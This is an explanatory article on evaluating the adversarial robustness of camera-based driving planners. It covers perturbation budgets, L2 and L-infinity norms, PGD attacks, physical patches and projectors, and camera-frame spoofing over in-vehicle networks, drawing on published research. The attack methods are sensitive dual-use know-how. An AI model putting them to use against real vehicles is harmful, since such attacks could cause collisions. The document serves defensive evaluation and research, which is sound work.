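# Evaluating the adversarial robustness of driving planners: perturbation norms, budgets and the relevance of small pixel noise

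## How a camera-based planner works and how pixel changes can mislead it

A driving planner is the part of an automated driving system that outputs the path the vehicle should follow, usually for the next few seconds. Many planners now use a trained neural network to compute that path from camera images. Small, deliberately calculated changes to an image's pixel values can sometimes change such a network's output a great deal, although a person would notice little or no difference in the image. Researchers call the array of changes an adversarial perturbation and the altered image an adversarial example.

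An evaluation of adversarial robustness measures how far the planner's path can go wrong while the perturbation stays within a fixed limit, called the perturbation budget and written ε (epsilon). A common budget is eight steps on the 256-level intensity scale of an ordinary digital image. Researchers disagree about whether a bad result at that budget means danger on the road, and much of the disagreement is about how the planner is built and how the perturbation gets into the image.

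### Modular, end-to-end and vision-language-action systems

The older design is a modular pipeline. As *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) describes it, a perception module detects objects and drivable areas, a prediction module forecasts how other road users will move over several seconds, a planning module generates the path, and a control layer turns the path into steering, throttle and braking. Autoware, an open-source driving platform, still uses a rule-based stack of this type by default in version 2.0.0, according to its *Autonomous driving stack architecture*.

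Autoware's default planner does not take images as input. The *Perception component design* lists its inputs: objects with predicted paths, the points of obstacles to avoid, a grid of blind spots and free space, and the state of traffic lights. A pixel change can affect the planned path only by corrupting one of these. The obstacle points come from lidar, a laser range sensor, so changing a camera image does not affect them. The traffic light state is more exposed, because Autoware recognises it from camera images and a map.

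An end-to-end planner removes the hand-designed interfaces. In *End-to-end Autonomous Driving*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2023) define such systems as "fully differentiable programs" that take raw sensor data and produce a plan or control actions. They date the idea to 1988, when a small network called ALVINN steered from a camera and a laser range finder. A current example is *AXE* (Lim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), built for a simulated driving challenge. Because these systems are differentiable, one can calculate how a tiny change to any number in them would alter the output. Engineers use this calculation to adjust the network's weights during training. An attacker can use the same calculation to find how changing each pixel would alter the output.

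Vision-language-action models (VLAs) add a language model. In NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), an encoder turns the camera images into tokens, the units a language model processes. The language model then generates a written chain of reasoning and a coarse path, which a separate decoder converts into smooth waypoints. The newest version for in-vehicle use, Alpamayo 2 Edge, has two billion parameters. NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026) gives its delay from pixels to path as 160 to 190 milliseconds. The model produces written reasoning only when the situation requires it. Autoware's documentation treats VLAs as one type of learned end-to-end driving, which is a sensible grouping for robustness testing because VLAs also use learned features to turn pixels into a path. The written reasoning adds an intermediate step that a perturbation might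 corrupt, since the decoder conditions the path on it.

### From one camera frame to a selected path

AXE is a convenient example for following a frame through an end-to-end planner because Lim and colleagues give the numbers at each stage. The planner takes eleven images of 512 × 256 pixels, along with the vehicle's own motion and twenty points along the intended route. Three front and front-side cameras each supply the current frame and the frames from half a second and one second earlier, while two rear cameras supply only the current frame.

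A visual encoder, here a vision transformer pre-trained on general images, converts each image into features, which are lists of numbers that summarise what each part of the image contains. Another network projects the front-camera features onto a bird's-eye-view (BEV) grid, a map of the surroundings from above with 112 × 112 cells. Other parts of the network use the learned features in this grid to identify objects and drivable area.

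AXE chooses a path from a fixed list of 8,192 candidate trajectories, which its designers obtained by clustering recorded driving. It scores every candidate against the current scene. The scores estimate whether the vehicle would cause a collision, stay on the drivable area and make progress, and how closely the candidate resembles human driving. A second network re-scores the best 256, and a feasibility check penalises candidates that leave the road or overlap with a detected object. AXE sends the candidate with the best final score to the controller as 40 positions and headings, one every tenth of a second for four seconds.

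*SparseDriveV2* (2026), which presents another planner of this family, condenses the last step into one formula:

τ* = arg max s(τ, o), taken over all τ in the candidate set.

Here o is the sensor input, τ a candidate path, s its score and τ* the path the vehicle will follow. The pixels affect the scores but not the candidates. Because the vehicle follows the candidate with the highest score, a small change in the scores can switch it to a different path. In an invented example, braking behind a stopped van scores 0.81 and driving on scores 0.79. A perturbation that lowers the first score by 0.015 and raises the second by the same amount makes the planner choose to drive on, and the vehicle hits the van.

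In *Off the Rails*, Bouzidi, Mkpong and colleagues (2026) built an attack on the step where the planner chooses a trajectory. They examined four planners that choose either from 4,096 or more stored trajectories or from a small set of typical ones. They argue that the leading candidates often score so closely that a limited perturbation can change which one is chosen, and note that none of the four planners checks the chosen path against geometry or vehicle dynamics before passing it on.

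AXE's check offers less protection than it might appear to, because it takes its detected objects and road outline from the same BEV grid as the scores. A perturbation that distorts the grid could therefore corrupt both the scores and the check. Lim and colleagues warn that objects the model fails to detect can pass the filter. A check based on lidar would not share this weakness.

Some end-to-end planners, such as the Autoware Foundation's *AutoE2E* (2026), output a single trajectory for each input, without sampling or choosing among candidates. An attacker therefore has to change the trajectory itself rather than make the planner select a different one. This may make sudden jumps less likely, but a lateral shift of a metre is enough to take the vehicle out of its lane.

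### What a change of eight levels does to an image

A colour image is an array of numbers. *RiSE-Drive* (2026), a planner that also scores candidates, represents each camera's image as a height × width × 3 array, with one channel each for red, green and blue. One AXE image therefore contains 512 × 256 × 3 = 393,216 values. In an ordinary 8-bit image, each value is a whole number from 0 (none of that colour) to 255 (the maximum).

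Software usually divides each value by 255 before the network processes the image, so that the scale runs from 0 to 1. One intensity level then equals about 0.004, and a budget of eight levels becomes 8/255, or about 0.031. The most common rule limits the largest change to any single value, so the attacker may raise or lower each of the 393,216 values independently by up to about 0.031.

| Channel value | Level before | Rescaled | Level after | Rescaled |
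|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey road, red | 120 | 0.471 | 128 | 0.502 |
| Grey road, green | 118 | 0.463 | 110 | 0.431 |
| Grey road, blue | 115 | 0.451 | 123 | 0.482 |
| Deep shadow, red | 12 | 0.047 | 20 | 0.078 |
| Headlight, red | 252 | 0.988 | 255 | 1.000 |

The grey pixel takes on a faint purple tint. The headlight value rises by only three levels because attack software clips values at 255, the top of the scale. Adding eight levels raises the shadow value by two thirds but the road surface value by 7%, so a single budget covers changes of quite different relative size.

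It also matters whether the evaluator changes the full camera frame or the smaller image that the network receives. For Alpamayo 1.5, an earlier model in the same series, NVIDIA specifies camera frames of 1080 × 1920 pixels, which the software shrinks to 320 × 576 for the network. Each input pixel therefore covers about eleven camera pixels. Eight levels of freely chosen noise on the network's input are not equivalent to eight levels on the camera frame, because shrinking the frame may smooth away part of the pattern.

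### From image classifiers to driving

Researchers first saw this phenomenon in image classifiers, networks that assign a picture a label such as "panda". In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found that they could make a classifier fail with perturbations too small to see, and they named the altered inputs adversarial examples. They used optimisation to search for the smallest change that would produce the wrong label. Other networks often misclassified the same altered images, including networks with a different design or different training images, an effect now called transfer.

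Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that deep networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like simple weighted sums. Earlier explanations had blamed the networks' extreme nonlinearity or overfitting to the training data. For example, a unit might multiply each of the 393,216 values of an AXE image by either +0.001 or −0.001 and add up the results. An attacker who knows the weights can raise every value with a positive weight by 8/255 (about 0.0314) and lower every value with a negative weight by the same amount. Every change then increases the sum, which rises by 393,216 × 0.0314 × 0.001, or about 12.3. If the attacker instead picks the direction of each change at random, the changes mostly cancel, and the sum typically shifts by about 0.02. The first perturbation has more than 600 times the effect of the second, even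 though both are equally large at every pixel.

The argument led directly to a fast attack, although real networks are not single sums and theorists have since proposed other explanations. Goodfellow and colleagues calculated the direction of change for each pixel that increases the classifier's error, then moved each pixel one step in that direction. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2018) repeats the standard illustration, in which a network labels a picture "panda" with 57.7% confidence and, after a change invisible to the eye, "gibbon" with 99.3%. Projected gradient descent, the attack most evaluators now use, repeats the step many times and keeps the total change within the budget.

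Early adversarial attacks on driving systems targeted perception. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Embodied AI*, list two attacks on traffic-sign classifiers from 2018, DARTS and RP2, both of which altered signs rather than image files. Attacks on object detectors appeared the same year, and an attack on software that tracks several vehicles at once followed in 2020. These attacks aim to change a label, a box or a track, which may not change how the car drives. Bouzidi and colleagues criticize earlier studies of end-to-end systems for measuring the damage to perception but not its effect on the choice of path. Their own attack targets the path instead of a label, trying to make the system choose paths that speed ahead, drift sideways or brake abruptly.

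### What the attacker knows, and where the change happens

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's architecture and weights, so they can calculate gradients, the pixel-by-pixel directions described above. A black-box attacker knows neither. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving* (Yan and Yin, 2025) describes how such an attacker can compute a perturbation on a different model and hope that it transfers, or send many altered images to the target and use its outputs, which may be detailed confidence scores or only final decisions. Bouzidi and colleagues chose white-box access as the strongest case a defender should plan for. It is also a realistic assumption for a publicly released planner, whose weights anyone can download, but much less so for a manufacturer's private model.

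Attacks can also be digital, altering the image data after the camera has produced it, or physical, altering the scene or the sensor before the image exists, for example with a sticker on a sign or a light shone at the lens. Either kind can be white-box or black-box. RP2 was a physical white-box attack, and Li and colleagues list black-box physical attacks from as early as 2018.

Researchers often apply the label "physical" to simulated attacks. Bouzidi and colleagues, for example, describe a physical attack in which a patch, a patterned area with no limit on its contrast, covers half of the box around a nearby vehicle. They used software to paste the patch into the images, rotating and scaling it at random to imitate changes of viewpoint. Such a test is closer to a real patch than free pixel noise is, but it leaves out the effects of printing, daylight and a camera lens.

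### Threat, laboratory artefact or measurement

Yan and Yin call adversarial examples "a huge risk" for automated driving. Bouzidi and colleagues call the robustness of planners that select among candidates a first-order safety question, because companies are adopting these planners and the digital attack raised collision rates to as much as 50% on recorded scenes. On this view, the small perturbation represents a change that an intruder in the vehicle's network might make to the camera feed.

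Sceptics argue that these figures reflect laboratory conditions. An intruder who can rewrite every frame before it reaches the planner could show it a different road, or perhaps send false steering commands, and would have little reason to keep each pixel change within eight levels. The attack may also be too slow, since Bouzidi and colleagues needed one to two seconds on a consumer graphics card to calculate the perturbation for one frame, while driving models commonly take ten frames a second. This second objection is weaker, because faster hardware or a perturbation prepared in advance might close the gap, and Li and colleagues cite work on real-time attacks against object detectors. Neither objection applies to physical patches, which need no access to the vehicle and no calculation on the road.

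The third reading does not require an attacker. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) defines an adversarial example as an input that is very close to a natural one but for which the network gives the wrong output. This definition does not depend on who might produce the input or why. A planner that abandons a safe path after a change of eight levels has a thin margin in that scene, and an engineer may want to know this even if nobody ever attacks the car. However, the margin is thin in one carefully calculated direction. Rain, glare and sensor noise are not calculated to do harm, and in the weighted sum above, random changes of the same size had less than a six-hundredth of the effect. A planner could therefore fail the adversarial test at eight levels and still drive steadily through far heavier ordinary noise.

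## Stating what the perturbation stands for

The images that a budget of eight levels allows form a set that mathematicians call a norm ball. Bouzidi and colleagues write theirs as

‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε,

where δ is the perturbation and the expression on the left is the largest change to any single value. The definition is exact, but it does not identify anything on a road that would produce those images. For that, a security evaluation needs a threat model, a description of what an attacker wants, knows and can do.

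A small-perturbation test can have at least four readings, and the norm ball suits only one of them well.

| What the perturbation stands for | Limit that matters most | Fit with a norm ball |
|---|---|---|
| A person alters an object in the scene | The object's area in the image, and what passers-by notice | Poor: a sticker changes few pixels by a lot |
| A person disturbs the sensor from outside | What the optics can add to the image | Poor: the changes are coarse and often large |
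| An intruder rewrites camera frames | Access to the network and the model, and computing time | Partial: the intruder can reach every pixel but has little need to keep changes small |
| A worst-case probe, with no attacker | The amplitude the evaluator chooses | Good |

### Altered objects and the stop-sign argument

Someone who puts a sticker on a sign controls only the part of the image that the sign occupies. Hamon and Junklewitz (2023), in *Exploring the Feasibility of Physical Adversarial Attacks*, express this with a mask M, an array that is 1 where the attacker can change the image and 0 elsewhere. The altered image is then x + M·δ, where x is the original. The attacker is limited mainly by area, because inside the mask they can use any colour a printer can produce. A white sticker on a dark surface, for example, may change a channel value by 200 levels. A norm ball of eight levels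 is a poor model of this attack because it excludes nearly every real sticker and includes faint changes to the sky and the road that no sticker on a sign could make.

Visibility matters too, but a perturbation need not be invisible. Hamon and Junklewitz note that RP2, the 2018 attack on traffic signs, was meant to pass for graffiti. An attacker may not need access to the model at all. In *Illusion of Depth*, Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues (2026) used simple repeating patterns, with no adversarial machine learning, to mislead stereo cameras, which estimate distance by comparing two views. On one commercial camera, an obstacle appeared up to 20 metres farther away or 12 metres closer than it was. In a real driving setting, half a second of the attack was enough to trigger emergency braking in a popular driving framework.

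Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, argued that the usual small-perturbation rules have little to do with security. By their count, well over fifty papers on defences had used nearly the same rules, under which the attacker receives an ordinary image and may change it only within a norm ball. They looked for a real product or service whose attackers would face such a limit, and found no compelling case in which the attacker needed a change that people could not distinguish from the original. Attackers with looser limits were easy to find. People who illegally stream pay-per-view boxing crop or re-film the picture to get past copyright filters, because their viewers put up with obvious changes, and spammers compose their images from scratch.

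"Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research" uses a stop sign as its main driving example. Suppose an attacker wants automated cars to crash at a particular junction. Subtly altering the sign takes expertise, may fail on the network the car really uses, and has to work despite changes in light, distance and angle. The attacker could instead put a bag over the sign or knock it down, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light. Wind already knocks signs down, so a self-driving car has to cope with a missing sign whether or not anyone attacks it.

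A network that reports no stop sign when the sign is lying in the grass has made no mistake, so making it perfectly robust to small perturbations would not make that junction any safer. Gilmer and colleagues warn more generally that if attackers can get what they want without causing an error in the model, research on adversarial examples may be missing something important about the system's security.

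An attacker may still have reasons to prefer a subtle pattern to knocking down a sign. A fallen sign also endangers human drivers, so somebody will probably report it, whereas a pattern that affects only automated cars might stay up for weeks and look like an accident afterwards. Gilmer and colleagues concede both advantages, longer use and better deniability, but answer that an attacker does not require them and can try a more visible change if an invisible one fails. That answer seems right for norm balls. The wish to avoid attention is a reason to test patterns that look like dirt or graffiti, but it does not support a limit of eight levels per pixel.

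Ian Goodfellow, one of the paper's authors, disagreed with his co-authors' argument that a model with fewer errors overall should be harder to attack. He replied that for security, the number of errors usually matters less than whether an attacker can find them easily, repeat them and reuse them on other models. Gradient attacks find such errors very reliably. His point explains why a planner with an excellent record on ordinary scenes could still be easy to attack, but it does not show that a real attacker would have to keep the changes small.

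Some attacks on a planner have no counterpart as simple as knocking over a sign. In Tencent Keen Security Lab's *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019), researchers stuck a few small markings on the road surface at a junction. A Tesla that was steering itself treated them as a continuation of its lane and moved into the oncoming lane. The markings were inconspicuous but visible, so this case too falls outside a small norm ball. According to MIT Technology Review's *Hackers trick Tesla's Autopilot into veering towards oncoming traffic*, a Tesla spokesperson called the attack unrealistic because the driver can override Autopilot at any time, but that reason does not apply to a vehicle without a driver.

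### Disturbances at the camera

An attacker can also interfere with the camera instead of the scene. In *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019), researchers fixed a printed sticker to the camera and filmed a keyboard and a street sign from several angles and distances. The overlay was visible in every case, but they judged that most people would dismiss it as dust. Electromagnetic and acoustic interference can also corrupt the image.

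The physics of the camera limits which perturbations are possible here. A sticker on the lens is far out of focus, so it produces soft blotches and, unlike PGD, cannot set neighbouring pixels independently. The attack in *GhostImage* (2020) aimed a projector at the camera. Optics prevent an attacker from projecting a picture straight onto the image sensor, so the attack exploited lens flare and the camera's automatic exposure. *GhostImage* also presents a model that predicts the position, colour and resolution of the resulting ghost images for a given arrangement of projector and camera. An evaluator concerned with this attacker could replace the norm ball with such a model and search only among patterns that the projector can produce.

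*Why Don't You Clean Your Glasses?* (2023) uses a see-through display in front of the lens, which gives the attacker finer control. A second sensor detects what is coming and selects the pattern to show. The researchers assumed the attacker would prepare the patterns in advance, because ordinary embedded hardware may be too slow to calculate them on the road.

### The intruder who rewrites frames

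Full-frame digital noise fits best with an intruder inside the vehicle's electronics, and this is how Bouzidi and colleagues justify their digital attack.

The first difficulty is getting into that position. In *Crash Course*, Marchiori, Brighente and Conti (2024) reviewed published attacks on automated vehicles and sorted the attacks' assumptions into four kinds: access to the model's weights, access to its outputs, control of its input, and the ability to place a physical object. An imperceptible full-frame perturbation needs control of the input, which they consider realistic only if the vehicle's internal network has basic weaknesses. A white-box attack also needs the weights, which manufacturers guard closely.

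Peri and Wool (2024), in *STOP! Camera Spoofing via the in-Vehicle IP Network*, showed that the first of these is possible, using a Kia Niro that they had fitted with a network camera and experimental driver-assistance software. They assumed an intruder who had already taken over another component on the same network. The link between camera and computer had no authentication, and their tool could replace whole frames, horizontal stripes or a small patch. They used it to insert stop signs and red lights, which a standard object detector recognised. The imagined attacker was a thief who wants the car to stop safely, and a plain picture of a stop sign serves that purpose better than noise.

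Tencent Keen Security Lab had full control of the Autopilot computer in a Tesla Model S. The team replaced the camera image with a slightly altered one before it reached the network that detects rain. People could hardly see the change, but it raised the network's rain score from 0.01 to 0.82, and the wipers started on a dry windscreen. This was a real small-perturbation attack on a production car, but the same access also let the researchers steer the car with a gamepad, at high speed in some driving modes. An intruder with that access would not need adversarial noise to cause a crash. Tesla later fixed the steering flaw, MIT Technology Review reported.

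Nobody in a moving car looks at the frames sent to the planner, so there needs to be a reason to require that the intruder's change be invisible. One possible reason is that investigators might look at recordings after a crash. Tencent Keen Security Lab found that the Tesla software saved copies of camera images for diagnosis. Whether a saved copy would contain the perturbation depends on where in the processing chain the intruder changes the image.

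The other reason is that software might check the frames, but an automatic check can miss a clearly visible stop sign. Peri and Wool built several checks, and those that compared consecutive frames detected the replacement of whole frames with few errors. On a large public set of driving videos, the same checks did no better than guessing at detecting a small inserted sign, although one of them did somewhat better than guessing on the researchers' own recordings.

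Faint noise might even be easier to detect than an inserted sign. The more successful of these checks counts how many pixels have each combination of hue and saturation, and raises an alarm when the counts change sharply. A change of eight levels was enough to turn the grey road pixel of the earlier example faintly purple, which moves its hue from orange to magenta and more than triples its saturation. An inserted sign leaves most of the frame unchanged, whereas full-frame noise could shift the colour of much of the road at once. Peri and Wool did not test faint noise, so this is only arithmetic, but it suggests that the limit for staying invisible to people is quite different from the limit for staying invisible to software. An evaluator with a particular detector in mind should use that detector's own threshold as the constraint.

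An intruder who can rewrite camera frames might still need a calculated perturbation in a narrow set of circumstances. Modern vehicles often put a filtering gateway between the camera network and the network that carries steering and braking commands, so the intruder may still be unable to steer the car directly. A false stop sign will stop the car but will not make it hit anything. If the intruder wants a collision, and a check would detect old footage of an empty road, a calculated perturbation might be the best remaining option. These conditions could occur together, but an evaluator who relies on them should say so and explain why the attacker would face them.

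Public evidence of real intrusions is thin. Upstream Security's *Automotive & Smart Mobility Global Cybersecurity Report 2026* (2026) counts 494 publicly reported incidents in 2025. Attackers used telematics and cloud systems in 67% of them and driver-assistance systems in 2%. Upstream does not describe the driver-assistance cases, of which there were about ten. All publicly known cases of tampering with a vehicle's camera data seem to come from research. This is weak evidence that real attacks are rare, since a victim might never notice such tampering and a manufacturer might not publish it. Upstream sells security services to the industry, so it has no obvious reason to undercount.

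### How much time the attacker has

Bouzidi and colleagues needed one to two seconds to calculate the perturbation for each frame, which is ten to twenty times too long for a planner that takes ten frames a second. A car at 50 km/h covers 14 to 28 metres in that time, so the perturbation would arrive after the car had passed the scene it was calculated for. Peri and Wool assume a strict version of this limit. Their attacker can copy the previous frame and insert prepared material, but cannot capture the current frame, alter it and send it on in time. They did not measure whether a faster attacker could.

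Work on image classifiers suggests that the gap is not fixed. *ROOM* (Guesmi, Khasawneh and colleagues, 2022) gave attacks a time budget as well as a noise budget. On ordinary photographs, with a noise budget of about six levels, standard PGD reached a 60% success rate only when given 1.6 seconds per image. The *ROOM* method reached the same rate at 16 images per second. It starts from a noise pattern prepared in advance for a given pair of true and false labels, because perturbations for the same pair resemble each other, and then adapts the pattern to the new image in a few steps.

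That is a speedup of about 26 times, on a graphics card that was already old. The same speedup would cut the attack of Bouzidi and colleagues to between 40 and 80 milliseconds per frame. It is uncertain whether it would carry over, because a planner has no labels and an attacker would need some equivalent, perhaps a reusable pattern that turns "brake" into "drive on". The computer running the attack would also have to be in the car or have a fast connection to it.

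An attacker can avoid the time limit by calculating in advance a single perturbation to use in every scene, but this is usually less effective. A single patch that Bouzidi and colleagues trained for all their scenes raised the collision rate of one planner, DiffusionDrive, from 1.3% to 13.6%, while noise calculated separately for each frame raised it to 38.4%. The two results are not directly comparable, because the patch covered a small area with no limit on contrast and the noise covered the whole front view. Still, they show that an evaluation with unlimited time per frame may overstate what an attacker on the road could do.

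One bad frame may not be enough to change how the car drives, either. Peri and Wool estimate that a false stop sign has to stay recognisable for at least 2.58 seconds to bring a car to a halt, or 52 consecutive frames at 20 frames a second. A planner computes a new path for each new image, so a single unsafe path may be replaced a tenth of a second later.

### A probe with no attacker

Most of these difficulties disappear if the perturbation does not stand for an attacker. Developers who test their own planner have the weights and can spend as long as they like on each frame, so the only remaining limit is the amplitude, which they choose.

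Small perturbations are useful even when stealth doesn't matter, because they let the evaluator reuse existing judgements about which paths are safe. To call a planner's output wrong, the evaluator must know what the right output would be. If the perturbation could change the scene itself, someone would have to look at every altered image and decide again which paths were safe. A change of eight levels per pixel value cannot realistically remove a van from a clear picture, so a path that was unsafe before the change is still unsafe after it. Gilmer and colleagues describe the norm ball as a way to apply a known label to nearby images without asking a person.

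They also report that Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy intended small-norm examples as a toy problem that was easy to evaluate and whose solution might help with harder problems. By 2018 that hope had mostly failed. The best defences trained directly against the chosen norm, and the protection did not seem to extend to other kinds of change. In a note to the same paper, Goodfellow still defends such work as basic research that may bear on security later. A driving planner's good score within the norm ball is evidence only about perturbations inside that ball, and does not show how the planner copes with a dirty lens or a camera that has shifted slightly in its mount. Moving an image sideways by one pixel hardly changes what a person sees, yet for most images it is a large perturbation in any of the usual norms.

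What the perturbation stands for also affects what a developer should do about a bad result, since making a model more robust often lowers its accuracy on ordinary images. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a comparison of image classifiers in which one hardened model was worth having only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time. A developer who expects no attackers would be worse off with that model. They might do better to treat the thin margin as a clue and look for ordinary scenes in which the planner is close to switching between the same two paths.

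### Rating how feasible the attack is

Cybersecurity engineers do not rate an attack by its success rate in the laboratory. They estimate risk as

risk = likelihood × impact,

and feasibility is part of the likelihood. Hamon and Junklewitz, who work at the European Commission's research centre, adapt this to machine learning. They divide feasibility into two parts. Reproducibility is whether someone could repeat the attack from the published description and code. Applicability is whether a malicious person could carry it out under real conditions. They do not expect precise numbers, because good measures and test data are lacking, and they regard threat models built on norm balls as of limited use for this purpose. They wrote when the EU's AI Act was still a proposal, and listed the measurement of robustness against attack among the unsolved technical problems of conformity testing.

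The digital attack of Bouzidi and colleagues would get a mixed rating on this scheme. It should be fairly easy to reproduce, since it uses 20 steps of ordinary PGD on a consumer graphics card. It is much harder to apply, because the attacker needs write access to the front camera's feed, the weights of the planner in that particular car, and either a far faster calculation or a perturbation that works without one. The impact could be a fatal collision, so a low likelihood is not enough to dismiss the risk. But the collision rate of up to 50% belongs in the impact term, because it is the chance of a collision in the benchmark once every other condition for the attack has been met.

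Likelihood can also change while the planner stays the same. Peri and Wool proposed a defence that randomly changes the width of each camera frame by a few pixels, so that material prepared for the wrong width arrives distorted. Against this defence, their best attack result was a stop sign that lasted 0.2 seconds, with a probability of 0.2%. Such a defence, or authentication on the camera link, could remove most of the risk from an intruder without changing the planner's score on a small-perturbation test.

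## Choosing between the L2 and L-infinity norms

An evaluator needs a norm to specify the amplitude of a perturbation. The two common norms, L-infinity and L2, can give very different sizes for the same perturbation. For example, faint noise over a whole frame and a small square that changes from black to white can have the same L2 norm, but the square has a much larger L-infinity norm.

Suppose an image has d channel values, and δᵢ is the change to the i-th of them. The two norms are

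‖δ‖∞ = the largest |δᵢ|

‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δ_d²).

The L-infinity norm depends only on the largest change, so altering one value by eight levels gives the same norm as altering all of them by eight levels. The L2 norm grows with every further change, and squaring gives large changes more weight. One change of 0.1 gives the same L2 norm as a hundred changes of 0.01. *Distance Metrics of Adversarial Perturbations* (Maaroof, 2025) lists a third measure, L0, which counts the changed pixels regardless of how much each one changes and suits patches better than noise.

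Dividing the L2 norm by √d gives the root-mean-square (RMS) change, a kind of typical change per value. The norms limit each other:

‖δ‖∞ ≤ ‖δ‖₂ ≤ √d · ‖δ‖∞.

The L2 norm of a perturbation equals its L-infinity norm when only one value changes, and equals √d times its L-infinity norm when all d values in the image change by the same amount. For a large image √d runs into the thousands, so perturbations with the same L-infinity norm can have very different L2 norms.

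The size of any budget also depends on the pixel scale. *Selection of Source Images Heavily Influences the Effectiveness of Adversarial Attacks* (2021) follows the usual convention and reports both norms for pixel values from 0 to 1, although its altered images are 8-bit. On the 0 to 255 scale, both norms would be 255 times as large.

### The PGD step in each norm

Each round of projected gradient descent (PGD) has three operations, which Agnihotri, Jung and Keuper (2023), in *CosPGD*, write out as separate equations. The attack takes a step that raises the loss, moves the perturbation back inside the budget, and clips the image to the valid pixel range. With g for the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixel values and α for the step size, the standard rules are:

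| | L-infinity, budget ε | L2, budget r |
|---|---|---|
| Step | δ ← δ + α · sign(g) | δ ← δ + α · g / ‖g‖₂ |
| Return to the budget | Clip each δᵢ to the range −ε to ε | δ ← δ · min(1, r / ‖δ‖₂) |

For an image of three values with gradient (4, −3, 0.1), an L-infinity step of 0.02 changes the values by (0.02, −0.02, 0.02), so the third value moves as far as the first although it has a fortieth of the influence. An L2 step of 0.05 changes them by about (0.04, −0.03, 0.001).

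Suppose the gradient stays the same for a second step. The L-infinity changes reach 0.04, and a budget of 0.03 cuts each of them to 0.03. The L2 perturbation reaches a length of 0.10, and a budget of 0.08 shrinks all three changes by a fifth, which keeps their proportions the same. The final clip to the valid pixel range can only make changes smaller, so the perturbation stays within its budget under either norm.

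### The worst case on a weighted sum

A weighted sum of pixel changes, w·δ = w₁δ₁ + w₂δ₂ + … + w_dδ_d, shows what each attacker does with the budget. Under an L-infinity budget, the attacker can choose every change separately. The term wᵢδᵢ is largest when δᵢ has the sign of wᵢ and the full size ε, which makes it ε|wᵢ|. Adding the terms gives

largest w·δ = ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w_d|) = ε‖w‖₁.

Under an L2 budget the changes compete for a shared allowance. The sum equals ‖w‖₂ · ‖δ‖₂ · cos θ, where θ is the angle between the weights and the perturbation. It is largest when the two point the same way, so the best perturbation is δ = r · w/‖w‖₂, and

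largest w·δ = r‖w‖₂.

An L-infinity attacker changes every input value by the maximum allowed amount, even values that barely affect the output, while an L2 attacker changes each value in proportion to how much it affects the output. PGD steps follow the same two rules, since each step treats the network as a weighted sum of its inputs over a short distance.

The difference depends on how evenly the weights are spread. In the earlier example, all 393,216 values of an AXE image had weights of ±0.001, and an L-infinity budget of 8/255 raised the sum by about 12.3. An L2 budget of r = 19.7, which allows the same RMS change, raises it by the same amount. Now suppose that 1% of the values, perhaps those showing a distant pedestrian, have weights of ±0.1 and the rest have weights of zero. The L-infinity attacker still raises the sum by about 12.3, but the L2 attacker can raise it by about 123 by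 changing each of the values in that 1% by 80 levels.

An evaluator can measure this spread on a real planner from a single gradient g, by calculating

‖g‖₁ / (√d · ‖g‖₂).

For a weighted sum, this ratio is the effect of the best L-infinity perturbation divided by the effect of the best L2 perturbation with the same RMS limit. It is 1 when all the weights have equal size, 0.1 in the pedestrian example, and about 0.8 when the weights follow a bell curve. A ratio near 1 means the choice of norm hardly matters for the first step of the attack.

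The same ratio applies to a possible fault in L2 attacks. The step equation in *CosPGD* uses the sign of the gradient, and Agnihotri and colleagues give an L2 version only of the projection that follows. An attack built exactly that way would spread its changes evenly across the pixels and then shrink them. On a weighted sum, it would achieve only this fraction of the true L2 worst case, so a planner that depended heavily on a few pixels would look more robust than it is.

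For a planner that selects among candidates, the formulas also give a first estimate of the smallest budget that changes the path. In the invented example of the stopped van, the scores for braking and driving on were 0.02 apart. Let g be the gradient of that difference. The choice flips once g·δ closes the gap, which takes a budget of about 0.02/‖g‖₁ in L-infinity or 0.02/‖g‖₂ in L2. This estimate is linear, and attacks take many steps because real networks are nonlinear.

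### What the same budget allows on a full-HD frame

A full-HD colour frame has 1920 × 1080 × 3 = 6,220,800 channel values. If every value changes by 8/255, the L2 norm of the change is √6,220,800 × 8/255, or about 78. An evaluator who wants an L2 budget equivalent to an L-infinity budget of 8/255 might therefore choose 78.

That budget covers every perturbation the L-infinity budget allows, and also some that look nothing like noise. Changing one value over its full range, from 0 to 1, adds 1 to the sum of squares. A budget of 78 allows about 6,120 such changes, enough to turn about 2,040 pixels, or a block of 45 × 45, from black to white. With a camera that sees 90 degrees from side to side, an adult about 36 metres away is 45 pixels tall. On a mid-grey road, where turning a pixel white changes each value by only half its range, the attacker could add a white block of about 90 × 90 pixels.

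L2 attacks need not produce blocks. PGD follows the gradient, so if the planner's sensitivity is spread over the frame, the perturbation will be too. But a reader can't tell from the number 78 whether the perturbation was spread out or concentrated in a block. Anyone reporting an L2 result should also give the largest single change or show the perturbation.

### Why an L2 budget does not carry over between resolutions

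A common L2 budget for photographs of 224 × 224 pixels is 3.0. Its meaning changes with the size of the image:

| Image | Channel values | L2 norm if every value changes by 8/255 | RMS change at an L2 norm of 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph, 224 × 224 | 150,528 | 12.2 | 2.0 levels |
| One AXE image, 512 × 256 | 393,216 | 19.7 | 1.2 levels |
| Alpamayo 1.5 network input, 576 × 320 | 552,960 | 23.3 | 1.0 level |
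| Full-HD frame, 1920 × 1080 | 6,220,800 | 78.2 | 0.3 levels |

A planner that withstands an L2 budget of 3.0 at full HD has passed a much easier test than a classifier that withstands the same budget on a small photograph. The full-HD budget would have to be about 19 to keep the RMS change at two intensity levels.

The weighted sum shows why L-infinity budgets are less sensitive to image resolution. Suppose the software shrinks a camera frame by averaging each k × k block of pixels into one. A weight w on one pixel of the small image corresponds to k² weights of w/k² on the camera frame. Their absolute values still add up to |w|, so the L-infinity worst case is unchanged. Their L2 norm is only |w|/k, so the L2 budget has to be k times as large to have the same effect.

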